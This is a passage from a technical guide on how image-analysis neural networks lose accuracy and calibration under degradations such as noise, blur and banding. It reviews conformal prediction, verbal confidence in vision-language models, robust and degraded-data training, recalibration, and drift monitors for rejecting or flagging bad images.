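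Swin-Tiny and the Gaussian process fit this pattern, and so does one of the Bayesian methods that Ovadia and colleagues tried on images of handwritten digits. That method was the least accurate on the original test images and had the lowest confidence overall, but it had the best Brier score when the digits were strongly rotated or shifted. A low ECE on degraded images can therefore be a side effect of low confidence everywhere. A classifier that gives every image 60% confidence would have an ECE of 0.35 when its accuracy is 95%, and an ECE of 0 if degradation lowered its accuracy to 60%. Plotting average confidence against severity would show whether confidence is low at every severity.

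The differences between the blood-smear methods are also statistically uncertain. Hasan and colleagues made 390 paired comparisons and found none significant, but with only five paired runs per comparison, none could have been. Even if one method did better in all five runs, the two-sided p-value would be 2/32, or 0.0625. The lack of significance is therefore not evidence that the methods perform equally well.

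A small change in training can matter as much as the choice of method. Hasan and colleagues compared versions of the ordinary network saved after epochs 14 and 16 of the same run (an epoch is one pass through the training images). Both versions classified every validation image correctly, but at noise severity 2 the epoch-16 version was 8 percentage points more accurate and its ECE was 0.11 lower.

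### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the size of an interval from errors on held-out images. For 95% intervals on the spot's position, the tester would measure the errors on clean images with known positions and find the distance that 95% of them do not exceed. That distance is 0.080 pixels if the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.041 pixels. Every later estimate gets an interval of plus or minus 0.080 pixels.

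Conformal prediction guarantees at least the nominal coverage on average, whatever the network or the shape of its errors, if new images come from the same source as the held-out ones. Degradation breaks that condition. At 100 photons, the fixed interval has 46% coverage, the same as the network that always states an error of 0.041 pixels. In tests by Gustafsson and colleagues, the coverage of conformal prediction fell along with that of the other methods.

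For a classifier, the method returns a set of classes instead of an interval. The rule for filling the set is called the score, and it determines how the set changes when the classifier becomes unsure. The LAC (least ambiguous classifier) score includes every class whose probability passes a threshold. APS (adaptive prediction sets) adds classes in order of probability while their total stays within a limit.

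Suppose a classifier counts the molecules in a frame, from one to four. Calibration on clean images set the LAC threshold at 30% and the APS limit at 90%.

| Probabilities of the four classes | LAC set | APS set |
|---|---|---|
| 85%, 10%, 3%, 2% | one class | one class |
| 28%, 26%, 24%, 22% | empty | three classes |

The second image is equally uncertain under both scores, but one score gives an empty set and the other gives a large one. If the classifier is confidently wrong, each set contains only one class, which is wrong.

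Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Predicted Class Correction*, measured the effect with the LAC score on ImageNet-C. They set the threshold on clean images for a coverage of 90%, which took an average of about 1.2 classes per set. The table shows some of their results:

| Corruption | Severity | Coverage | Average classes per set | Empty sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5 | 75% | 1.36 | 10% |
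| Defocus blur | 3 | 50% | 1.15 | 27% |
| Defocus blur | 5 | 23% | 0.76 | 50% |
| Photon noise | 3 | 47% | 1.24 | 21% |
| Photon noise | 5 | 11% | 0.71 | 49% |
| Contrast | 5 | 5% | 0.32 | 76% |

An empty set is a useful warning if the program treats it as a refusal to answer, but under the strongest photon noise, about half of the images still received a non-empty set. Those sets contained 1.4 classes on average, hardly more than on clean images, and only 22% of them included the correct class. The average set size alone would be misleading, because it fell as the classifier got worse.

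The empty sets also show that this classifier's confidence fell on many images, since no class reached the threshold for them. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that a network's outputs move towards a constant as images become less like the training images. But many of the satellite encoders kept high confidence when their accuracy was close to chance. Overconfidence on degraded images is common, but its size depends on the network.

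The APS score kept more of its coverage than LAC in tests by Sharma and Dutta (2026), reported in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*. The tests used models that match pictures to written class names, with thresholds set for 90% coverage on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On drawings of the same classes, APS covered about 86% and LAC between 77% and 84%. On photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, APS covered 65% to 82% and LAC 29% to 45%.

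The drawback was that APS produced larger sets. For the CLIP model, the average set grew from 11.6 classes on the original kind of photograph to 15.6 on the newer photographs of ImageNetV2. These figures show how the scores differ, but they don't measure how much coverage APS would lose under noise, because neither the drawings nor the new photographs are degraded images.

The average also hid failures in individual classes. On the drawings, 10 to 12% of classes had coverage below 70%, and the worst had 0% coverage. Accuracy and confidence on the original photographs hardly predicted which classes would fail. Sharma and Dutta also tried a separate threshold for each class, but the thresholds from photographs did not suit the drawings.

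### Confidence stated in words

Vision-language models answer written questions about pictures, and a user can ask them how confident they are in their answers. In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) asked this of GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, which have all since been replaced by much stronger models. The researchers added noise, defocus blur and JPEG compression at five severities to pictures for 36 easy and 29 hard questions.

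On the easy questions, all three models were overconfident at every severity. ECE generally rose with severity, most clearly for noise. GPT-4 Vision had the lowest ECE, but it refused to answer more often than the other two under defocus blur. Borszukovszki and colleagues left refusals out of the scores, so a model that declined its hardest questions would look better calibrated.

Those models did not provide the probabilities they assigned to their words. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, used two small open models that do. One measure of confidence was the percentage the model wrote in its answer. The other, internal confidence, was the average probability the model assigned to the pieces of text in that answer. The test used 100 food photographs, each with four possible answers, and six degradations at three severities.

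For the model Qwen2-VL-2B, the written confidence averaged between 87% and 90% in every condition. The table compares how well the two measures separated right answers from wrong ones:

| Images | Accuracy | AUROC, written confidence | AUROC, internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strongest glare | 87% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Strongest motion blur | 93% | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Medium low light | 92% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
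| Strongest low light | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The result on clean images rests on a single wrong answer, so it is very weak evidence. The glare, blur and medium low-light results rest on between 7 and 13 errors each and consistently favour internal confidence. The second model, SmolVLM, rarely wrote a percentage. Its internal confidence also did better than guessing on average, but many of the individual results were too uncertain to show whether it did.

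At the most severe low-light setting, with brightness cut to 15% and noise added, both measures failed. Qwen's accuracy fell below the 25% expected from guessing, while its written confidence fell by only 3 percentage points and its internal confidence by 6. SmolVLM's internal confidence was also no better than chance.

Temperature scaling failed the same way it had for Swin-Tiny. On clean images, Ferdous chose a T of 0.5, which raised confidence and lowered ECE from 0.090 to 0.002. Under the most severe low light, the same setting raised ECE from 0.650 to 0.756. Both models have about two billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the far larger models now in wide use.

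### Measurement tasks

Evidence is much scarcer for estimators of a quantity. The closest test to the spot example is the fluid-flow study *On Uncertainty Prediction for Deep-Learning-based Particle Image Velocimetry*. It compares three ways to estimate uncertainty: training a second network to predict the first network's errors, measuring the disagreement among four flow networks, and measuring the disagreement among one network's outputs for four rotations of the same images.

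The table shows the change from undegraded images to the strongest noise or blur. The rank correlation measures whether larger stated uncertainties accompany larger errors. A value of 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means none.

| Source of uncertainty | Coverage of 95% interval, noise | Rank correlation, noise | Rank correlation, blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second network | 90% → 83% | 0.73 → 0.28 | 0.88 → 0.20 |
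| Four networks | 67% → 70% | 0.49 → 0.37 | 0.82 → −0.33 |
| Four rotations | 77% → 79% | 0.47 → 0.43 | 0.38 → 0.01 |

The second network performed best on clean images and worsened the most under noise. For the other two methods, coverage rose slightly while the ordering of the errors became worse, so they would have appeared slightly better if judged by coverage alone. Under the strongest blur, the four networks tended to disagree less where the error was larger, perhaps because they made the same mistakes.

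Coverage in the blur test was between 98% and 100% throughout, so the intervals were too wide even before any blur. It can't be compared with coverage in the noise test, because the four networks' coverage on undegraded images was 67% in the noise test and 100% in the blur test. The text describes an interval of two stated uncertainties on each side, but the printed formula uses one, for which the ideal coverage would be 68%. The rank correlations don't depend on which definition was used.

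The ranking of the methods reversed on unfamiliar scenes. On two computer-generated scenes from a different dataset, the second network's intervals covered only 5% and 12% of the true values, while the other two methods covered between 49% and 67%. The second network had learned its uncertainties only from errors on the training images.

Other results for measurements are mixed. Kim and Kim's electron-spectroscopy network kept nearly the right coverage on a real 12-second scan, while the spacecraft estimator described earlier had very large errors on real photographs. With so few studies, all on different instruments, we can't give a typical rate at which coverage falls as photon count drops or blur widens.

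None of the calibration studies in this section tested banding, slow gain drift, or missing pixels and lines. The closest conditions they tested were cloud, which hides part of the scene but also adds its own bright pattern, and changes in overall brightness. Brightness changes did fairly little harm to the blood-smear classifiers, but this is weak evidence about an estimator of brightness, because its answers would shift with the gain.

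## What to do when an estimator fails the test

The right repair depends on why the estimator failed, and the test measurements usually narrow down the cause. The checks in this table distinguish between the likely causes.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness bias grows with gain loss, while the random error hardly changes | The image's brightness scale has changed | Divide the images by the known gain | Correct the gain |
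| Position errors along one axis don't shrink when frames are averaged | Fixed row or column pattern | Average many frames of a uniform field | Remove the measured pattern |
| Error jumps at the first missing pixels | The network treats fill values as measurements | Change the fill value but not the missing pixels | Supply a mask, or train with missing pixels |
| Efficiency falls as blur increases | The training images were sharper | Train a dedicated network at that blur | Train on blurred images |
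| Estimates are efficient, but intervals are too narrow | The stated uncertainty doesn't follow the severity | Calculate the mean square of the standardised residuals | Recalibrate on degraded images |
| Error rises suddenly beyond a threshold | Too little signal, or images outside the training range | See whether a maximum-likelihood fit fails at the same severity | Refuse such images, or extend the training range |

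If a maximum-likelihood fit fails at the same severity as the network, retraining is unlikely to help much, and the laboratory needs more light or sharper focus.

Bias should be corrected before the uncertainty estimates are adjusted. After the 10% loss of digital gain, the 95% intervals would have to widen to about ±200 photons to bring the mean square of the standardised residuals to 1, compared with ±62 photons after correcting the gain.

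### Correcting the input

Correcting the input without changing the network works for reversible changes such as a known gain loss, but it can't restore information lost to low light or blur. To correct the 10% gain loss, the program divides each image by 0.9 before passing it to the network. If the gain measurement is off by 1%, a bias of 10 photons remains, and clean images have the same small error.

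For fixed stripes, the program can subtract a column pattern measured with the shutter closed. With 400 rows, 100 frames and a read noise of 2 photons, the measured offsets are accurate to about 0.01 photons, so subtracting them adds almost no error to clean images.

Estimating the stripes from the image being corrected is riskier. The column through the centre of the spot contains about 300 photons, an average of 20 per pixel in a 15-row image. Subtracting each column's average would remove the spot's entire brightness along with the stripes. Subtracting the column median is safer because the centre column's median is only about 1 photon.

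Masks can also repair a failure without retraining, as Albughdadi's test with missing satellite data showed, but the mask has to be correct. In *Look at What Matters*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained networks to grade diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. In one experiment, they made a white marker in the corner of the training images correlate with disease severity. The mask was meant to exclude everything outside the retina, but it selected pixels by brightness, so it included the marker.

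Adding the marker to test images changed the predicted grade for 59% of images in one dataset and 77% in another. The researchers then restricted the mask to the largest connected bright region, which reduced both figures to 0.3% without retraining the networks. When they put the marker on the retina instead, the mask could not exclude it, and about half of the grades still changed.

### Training on degraded images

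If the input can't be corrected, the next option is to degrade some of the training images and leave their labels unchanged. The network then learns which features remain useful at lower quality. If it also outputs a variance, it learns how large its errors are on degraded images.

Degrading a small share of the training images can recover most of the accuracy a network loses on degraded images. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 with between 0% and 100% of the training images degraded, and repeated each setting ten times. One degradation was salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. On images with 20% of pixels affected, a network trained only on clean images was about 25% accurate. Degrading 10 to 20% of the training images raised this to about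 91%, and accuracy on clean images fell only from about 92% to 91%.

For a blur of 2 pixels, training with the same share of degraded images raised accuracy from about 20% to above 80%. Accuracy on clean images fell much more when most of the training images were blurred, so it makes sense to start with a small share. These gains apply to images with the same kind and strength of degradation as in training.

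For missing data, the equivalent is to blank parts of the input at random. Kurosawa (2026), in *Two kinds of robustness are not the same*, did this with detectors that looked for events such as small earthquakes and machine faults in eight-channel sensor recordings, not images. During training, each channel had a 20% chance of being set to zero, but at least one was always kept. Kurosawa calls this sensor-dropout. Unlike ordinary dropout, which switches off units inside the network, it blanks inputs.

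The score was AUC, another name for AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen recording with an event gets a higher score than one without. These are the results for a detector called CEPHALON, which has several parallel pathways:

| Channels lost | AUC, ordinary training | AUC, sensor-dropout training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.741 | 0.982 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.543 | 0.586 |

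The training did not measurably reduce performance on complete data, though the task was so easy that a small loss might not have shown. It hardly helped when seven channels were lost, which random blanking at 20% produces only about once in 12,000 training examples. Two simple convolutional networks trained the same way did better with seven channels lost, with AUCs of about 0.75, so the parallel pathways were not needed to tolerate lost sensors.

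Kurosawa treats noise tolerance as separate from tolerance of lost sensors, and the results support this. At −5 decibels, where the noise has about three times the power of the signal, CEPHALON scored 0.899 with sensor-dropout training and 0.603 without it. None of the detectors had trained on added noise, so the benefit carried over to a different degradation. But the two convolutional networks with the same training scored only 0.51 and 0.50, although they tolerated lost sensors well. Kurosawa concludes that the training was the main cause of CEPHALON's noise tolerance. The training was clearly not enough by itself, and Kurosawa suggests that it works together with that network's more flexible early layers.

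### Giving the network the noise level

Training on degraded images can make estimates on clean ones less certain. For example, when the network is trained with a gain that varies by 5%, its error estimate for a 1,000-photon spot has to be 59 photons even when the gain is correct, compared with 32 from photon noise alone.

The remedy is to measure the gain and give it to the network as an extra input, for example as an image layer with the same value in every pixel. The network can take exposure, blur width and read noise in the same way, and read noise can have a different value for each pixel. In training, the simulator supplies the true values. If the laboratory can measure the gain to within 1%, the achievable error falls from 59 photons to about 34.

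Giving the network the measured gain as an input requires retraining, and the estimates then depend on the accuracy of that measurement. Suppose the gain drops by 10% but the program still supplies the old value. The network then estimates 900 photons with a stated error of 34, and its 95% interval contains the true brightness only about 11% of the time, compared with 71% for the network without a gain input. Training with small errors in the supplied values makes the network less dependent on them, but very large errors still need a separate alarm.

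### Holding out whole families

After a network has been trained on a degradation, testing it on that degradation can still show whether it handles known conditions, but not how it handles unfamiliar ones.

In the retinal study, for example, Zhang and colleagues trained their network to give similar answers for a clean photograph and a copy with blur, noise or lower resolution. They then tested it on photographs from datasets not used in training, degraded in the same three ways. They scored it with quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement with the correct grades and counts large disagreements most. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

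| Training | Kappa, clean | Loss under blur | Loss at half resolution | Loss under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without consistency training | 0.690 | 0.081 | 0.082 | 0.056 |
| With consistency training | 0.704 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.036 |

This repair works well and doesn't worsen performance on clean images. The test used new datasets but familiar kinds of degradation, so we can't use the loss of 0.004 to predict the effect of uneven lighting or missing lines.

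Studies differ in how many corruption types they hold out for testing. *RECAP* (2026) trains only on clean handwritten digits and tests on all 15 of ImageNet-C's corruption types. This is a strict test of unseen conditions, but it rules out training on degraded images. *BIRD* (2025) starts from networks trained to withstand 15 types, transfers their robustness to other networks, and tests those on four further types. Each of the four closely resembles some of the 15. For example, Gaussian blur resembles the defocus blur used in training, so success on it is only weak evidence of robustness to unfamiliar damage.

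A stricter compromise is to hold out a whole family of corruptions from training. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) sorts image corruptions into six families by mechanism, which is a reasonable starting point. Families can overlap, as pixelation does with noise and blur, so a tester who holds out blur should also leave pixelation out of training.

For the spot network, the families could be noise, blur, drift, banding and missing data. The procedure is:

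1. Train five networks, each on all the families except one. For the noise family, keep the ordinary photon noise of a full exposure in the training images.
2. Test each network on the family that its training left out.
3. Compare its error with that of a network trained only on clean images and one trained on all five families.

Suppose that under column banding the x error is 0.12 pixels for the network trained on clean images, 0.06 for the one trained on all five degradation families, and 0.10 for the one trained on every family except banding. Training on the other four families then gives a third of the improvement that training on all five gives.

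The laboratory can still use the network trained on all five families. The held-out results indicate how well a network trained this way might handle a fault that nobody anticipated. If the designers change the network because of a held-out result, that family is no longer a fair test. Keeping one family unused until the final version preserves a fair test.

### Training for the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average error on the training images. Distributionally robust training instead minimises the largest average error over all data distributions within a chosen distance of the training data. This distance, called the radius, sets how large a change in the data the network should withstand.

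*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems* applies this to networks that sharpen blurred images. It keeps the true scenes fixed and varies only how the instrument records them, which matches the definition of a degradation. In practice, training makes several noisy copies of each blurred image and combines their squared errors ℓ₁ to ℓ_M as

$$T\ln\left(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}e^{\ell_m/T}\right)$$

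This is close to the ordinary average when T is large and approaches the largest error when T is small. If two copies have errors of 1 and 4 and T is 1, the result is 3.4 instead of the average of 2.5, and about 95% of the training signal comes from the worse copy. A larger radius leads to a smaller T.

The study trained this robust network using noise-free images of handwritten digits, and an ordinary network of the same design using images with Gaussian noise of one fixed strength. Both were trained with only a 1-pixel Gaussian blur, and neither was trained on Poisson noise. The robust network performed better than the ordinary one on Poisson noise and had lower error on four new blurs, including a 9-pixel motion blur.

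In a tomography test, the ordinary network was trained at 1,000 photons per measurement, and both networks were tested at counts down to 30. They performed about equally well at 1,000 photons, and the robust network's advantage grew as the count fell. At 30 photons, the relative noise is nearly six times that at 1,000, so the ordinary network was far outside its training range. The study didn't compare the robust network with one trained on the whole range of photon counts, so it doesn't show whether worst-case training is better than training on the right noise when that noise is known in advance.

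A large radius also reduces accuracy on good images. In a comparison of two extreme radii, the network with the small radius was more accurate at low noise, and the one with the large radius was more accurate at high noise but gave smoother images. The tester can choose the radius by plotting a degradation curve for each candidate.

The same idea can widen stated uncertainties. *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (Laplante, Hikida and colleagues, 2026) applies it to posterior networks trained on few simulations, which tend to be overconfident. It improved coverage and calibration on the paper's benchmark problems. The method is designed for a shortage of training examples, so its effect on degraded images is still unknown.

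### Recalibrating on degraded data

Recalibration changes the stated uncertainties but not the estimates. It needs little computing and should follow any retraining, because retraining changes the errors. The calibration data should include the degradation. The satellite-encoder study found that a temperature fitted to clean images did not reduce overconfidence under cloud.

The simplest way to correct a standard error is to multiply it by the root mean square of the standardised residuals. The network that always outputs a standard error of 0.041 pixels needs a factor of 1 at 1,000 photons, 1.4 at 500, 2 at 250 and 3.2 at 100. The network also estimates brightness, so the program can use that estimate to choose the factor and keep the intervals narrow for clean images.

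A single factor for all four light levels works less well. It would be about 2.1, which would double the width of the intervals on clean images and still give only 80% coverage at 100 photons.

Conformal prediction can also use degraded images with known answers. With n such images, the 95% interval extends to the error whose rank, counting from the smallest, is 0.95(n + 1) rounded up. This requires at least 19 images, and with exactly 19 the interval extends to the largest error. Coverage then averages 95% over many such sets of images, but for any one set it typically differs from 95% by about 5 percentage points. With 1,000 images, the typical difference is 0.7 points.

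Degraded images often have no known answers. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, tried to repair a classifier's prediction sets in this situation. Treating the classifier's own answers as correct doesn't work. The class it chooses always has the best score, so the resulting threshold allows at most one class per set, and coverage can't exceed the classifier's accuracy.

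The method replaces the classifier's answer with a random class whenever its uncertainty exceeds a limit. Random classes usually have worse scores, which raises the threshold and enlarges the prediction sets. The method uses clean images with known labels to set the limit so that it randomises as few answers as possible while keeping the desired coverage.

They tested it with a coverage target of 80% on images with altered appearance and added noise. Each cell gives the coverage and the average number of classes per set. The last column shows what calibration with the correct labels would achieve.

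| Images | Calibrated on clean images | Repaired without labels | Calibrated on labelled degraded images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, mild noise | 76%, 0.9 | 90%, 1.5 | 80%, 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, strongest noise | 30%, 0.8 | 78%, 4.8 | 80%, 5.1 |
| CIFAR-100, strongest noise | 56%, 5.0 | 86%, 24.6 | 80%, 17.1 |
| Handwritten digits, strongest noise | 24%, 0.4 | 53%, 2.3 | 80%, 5.5 |

On CIFAR-10 under the strongest noise, the repair nearly reached the target coverage, with sets about as large as those from correct labels. Those sets contain almost half of the ten classes, however, so they are not very informative. Under mild noise, the sets were larger than necessary. On the digits, coverage remained far below the target, possibly because the classifier was too confident in its wrong answers for the method to randomise enough of them. Even a few labelled degraded images are therefore useful,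 at least for checking whether the repair has worked.

### Refusing or flagging bad images

When no repair restores useful accuracy, the program should reject the image or flag it for a person to check. It can reject an image when the estimator's stated error is too large, or when the measured severity of a degradation exceeds the limit found in the degradation test. The second rule is safer if the stated error failed the test.

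Rejecting images leaves less data, and the rejected images are not a random sample. If half of the molecules have 1,000 photons and half have 100, rejecting the dim ones raises the average brightness of the sample from 550 photons to 1,000. The tester should therefore report how many images the program rejects at each severity of degradation, and how many clean images it rejects.

A monitor can also look for gradual changes over many images. Mousist built one for a model that looks at thermal satellite images and estimates what percentage of each image six classes cover, including water, cloud and ice. The monitor needs no correct answers. It asks for the same percentages in six differently worded prompts and measures how much the answers disagree. If prompt i gives the percentage pᵢ for a class, the disagreement is

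$$e=\sqrt{\frac1{15}\sum_{i<j}(p_i-p_j)^2}$$

where the sum covers the 15 pairs of prompts. If five answers are 20% and one is 30%, the disagreement is 5.8 percentage points.

A running total for each class then shows whether disagreement has risen. Mousist subtracts the average disagreement on clean images, divides by its standard deviation to get z, and updates the total S with every new image:

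$$S_t=\max(0,\ S_{t-1}+z_t-0.25)$$

The monitor suspends a class when its total passes 14.54, a limit chosen to give a 5% chance of any false alarm in simulated clean sequences. If disagreement rises by one standard deviation and stays there, the alarm comes after about 20 images.

Mousist ran 135 clean images through the model, then ran the same images with column banding at five increasing strengths. A second experiment used Gaussian blur of up to 4 pixels. The table shows the average error in percentage points on clean images and at the strongest degradation.

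| Class | Clean error | Error under banding | Suspended | Error under blur | Suspended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice and snow | 2.7 | 20.3 | yes | 2.5 | yes |
| Land | 18.3 | 25.1 | yes | 19.9 | yes |
| Cloud shadow | 4.8 | 6.5 | yes | 5.3 | yes |
| Clouds | 12.8 | 15.0 | no | 13.4 | yes |
| Water | 6.0 | 5.6 | no | 9.7 | yes |
| Cloud shadow over water | 0.7 | 0.7 | no | 0.7 | no |

Under banding, the monitor suspended three of the six outputs, and all three had become less accurate. The most valuable suspension was for ice and snow, because the error had risen more than sevenfold. But the monitor did not suspend the clouds output, although its error had risen by 2.2 points. Under blur, the monitor suspended five outputs, including clouds, where the error had risen by only 0.6 points, and ice and snow, where the error had fallen slightly.

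Disagreement among the six answers is a sign that the model's behaviour has changed, but only a rough guide to its accuracy, because the answers come from the same model and the same image and can all be wrong in the same way. The evidence is also limited, since the 135 images overlap and come from only 15 scenes. The running totals carried over from each severity to the next, so the severity at which an alarm occurred is not a tolerance limit.

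For a measuring instrument, a known reference can reveal shared errors, which don't show up as disagreement. Suppose the laboratory regularly measures a fluorescent bead that should give 1,000 photons, divides the shortfall by the normal random error of 32 photons, and feeds the result into the same running total. A 10% loss of gain would trigger an alarm after about five measurements, and a 2% loss after about 40.
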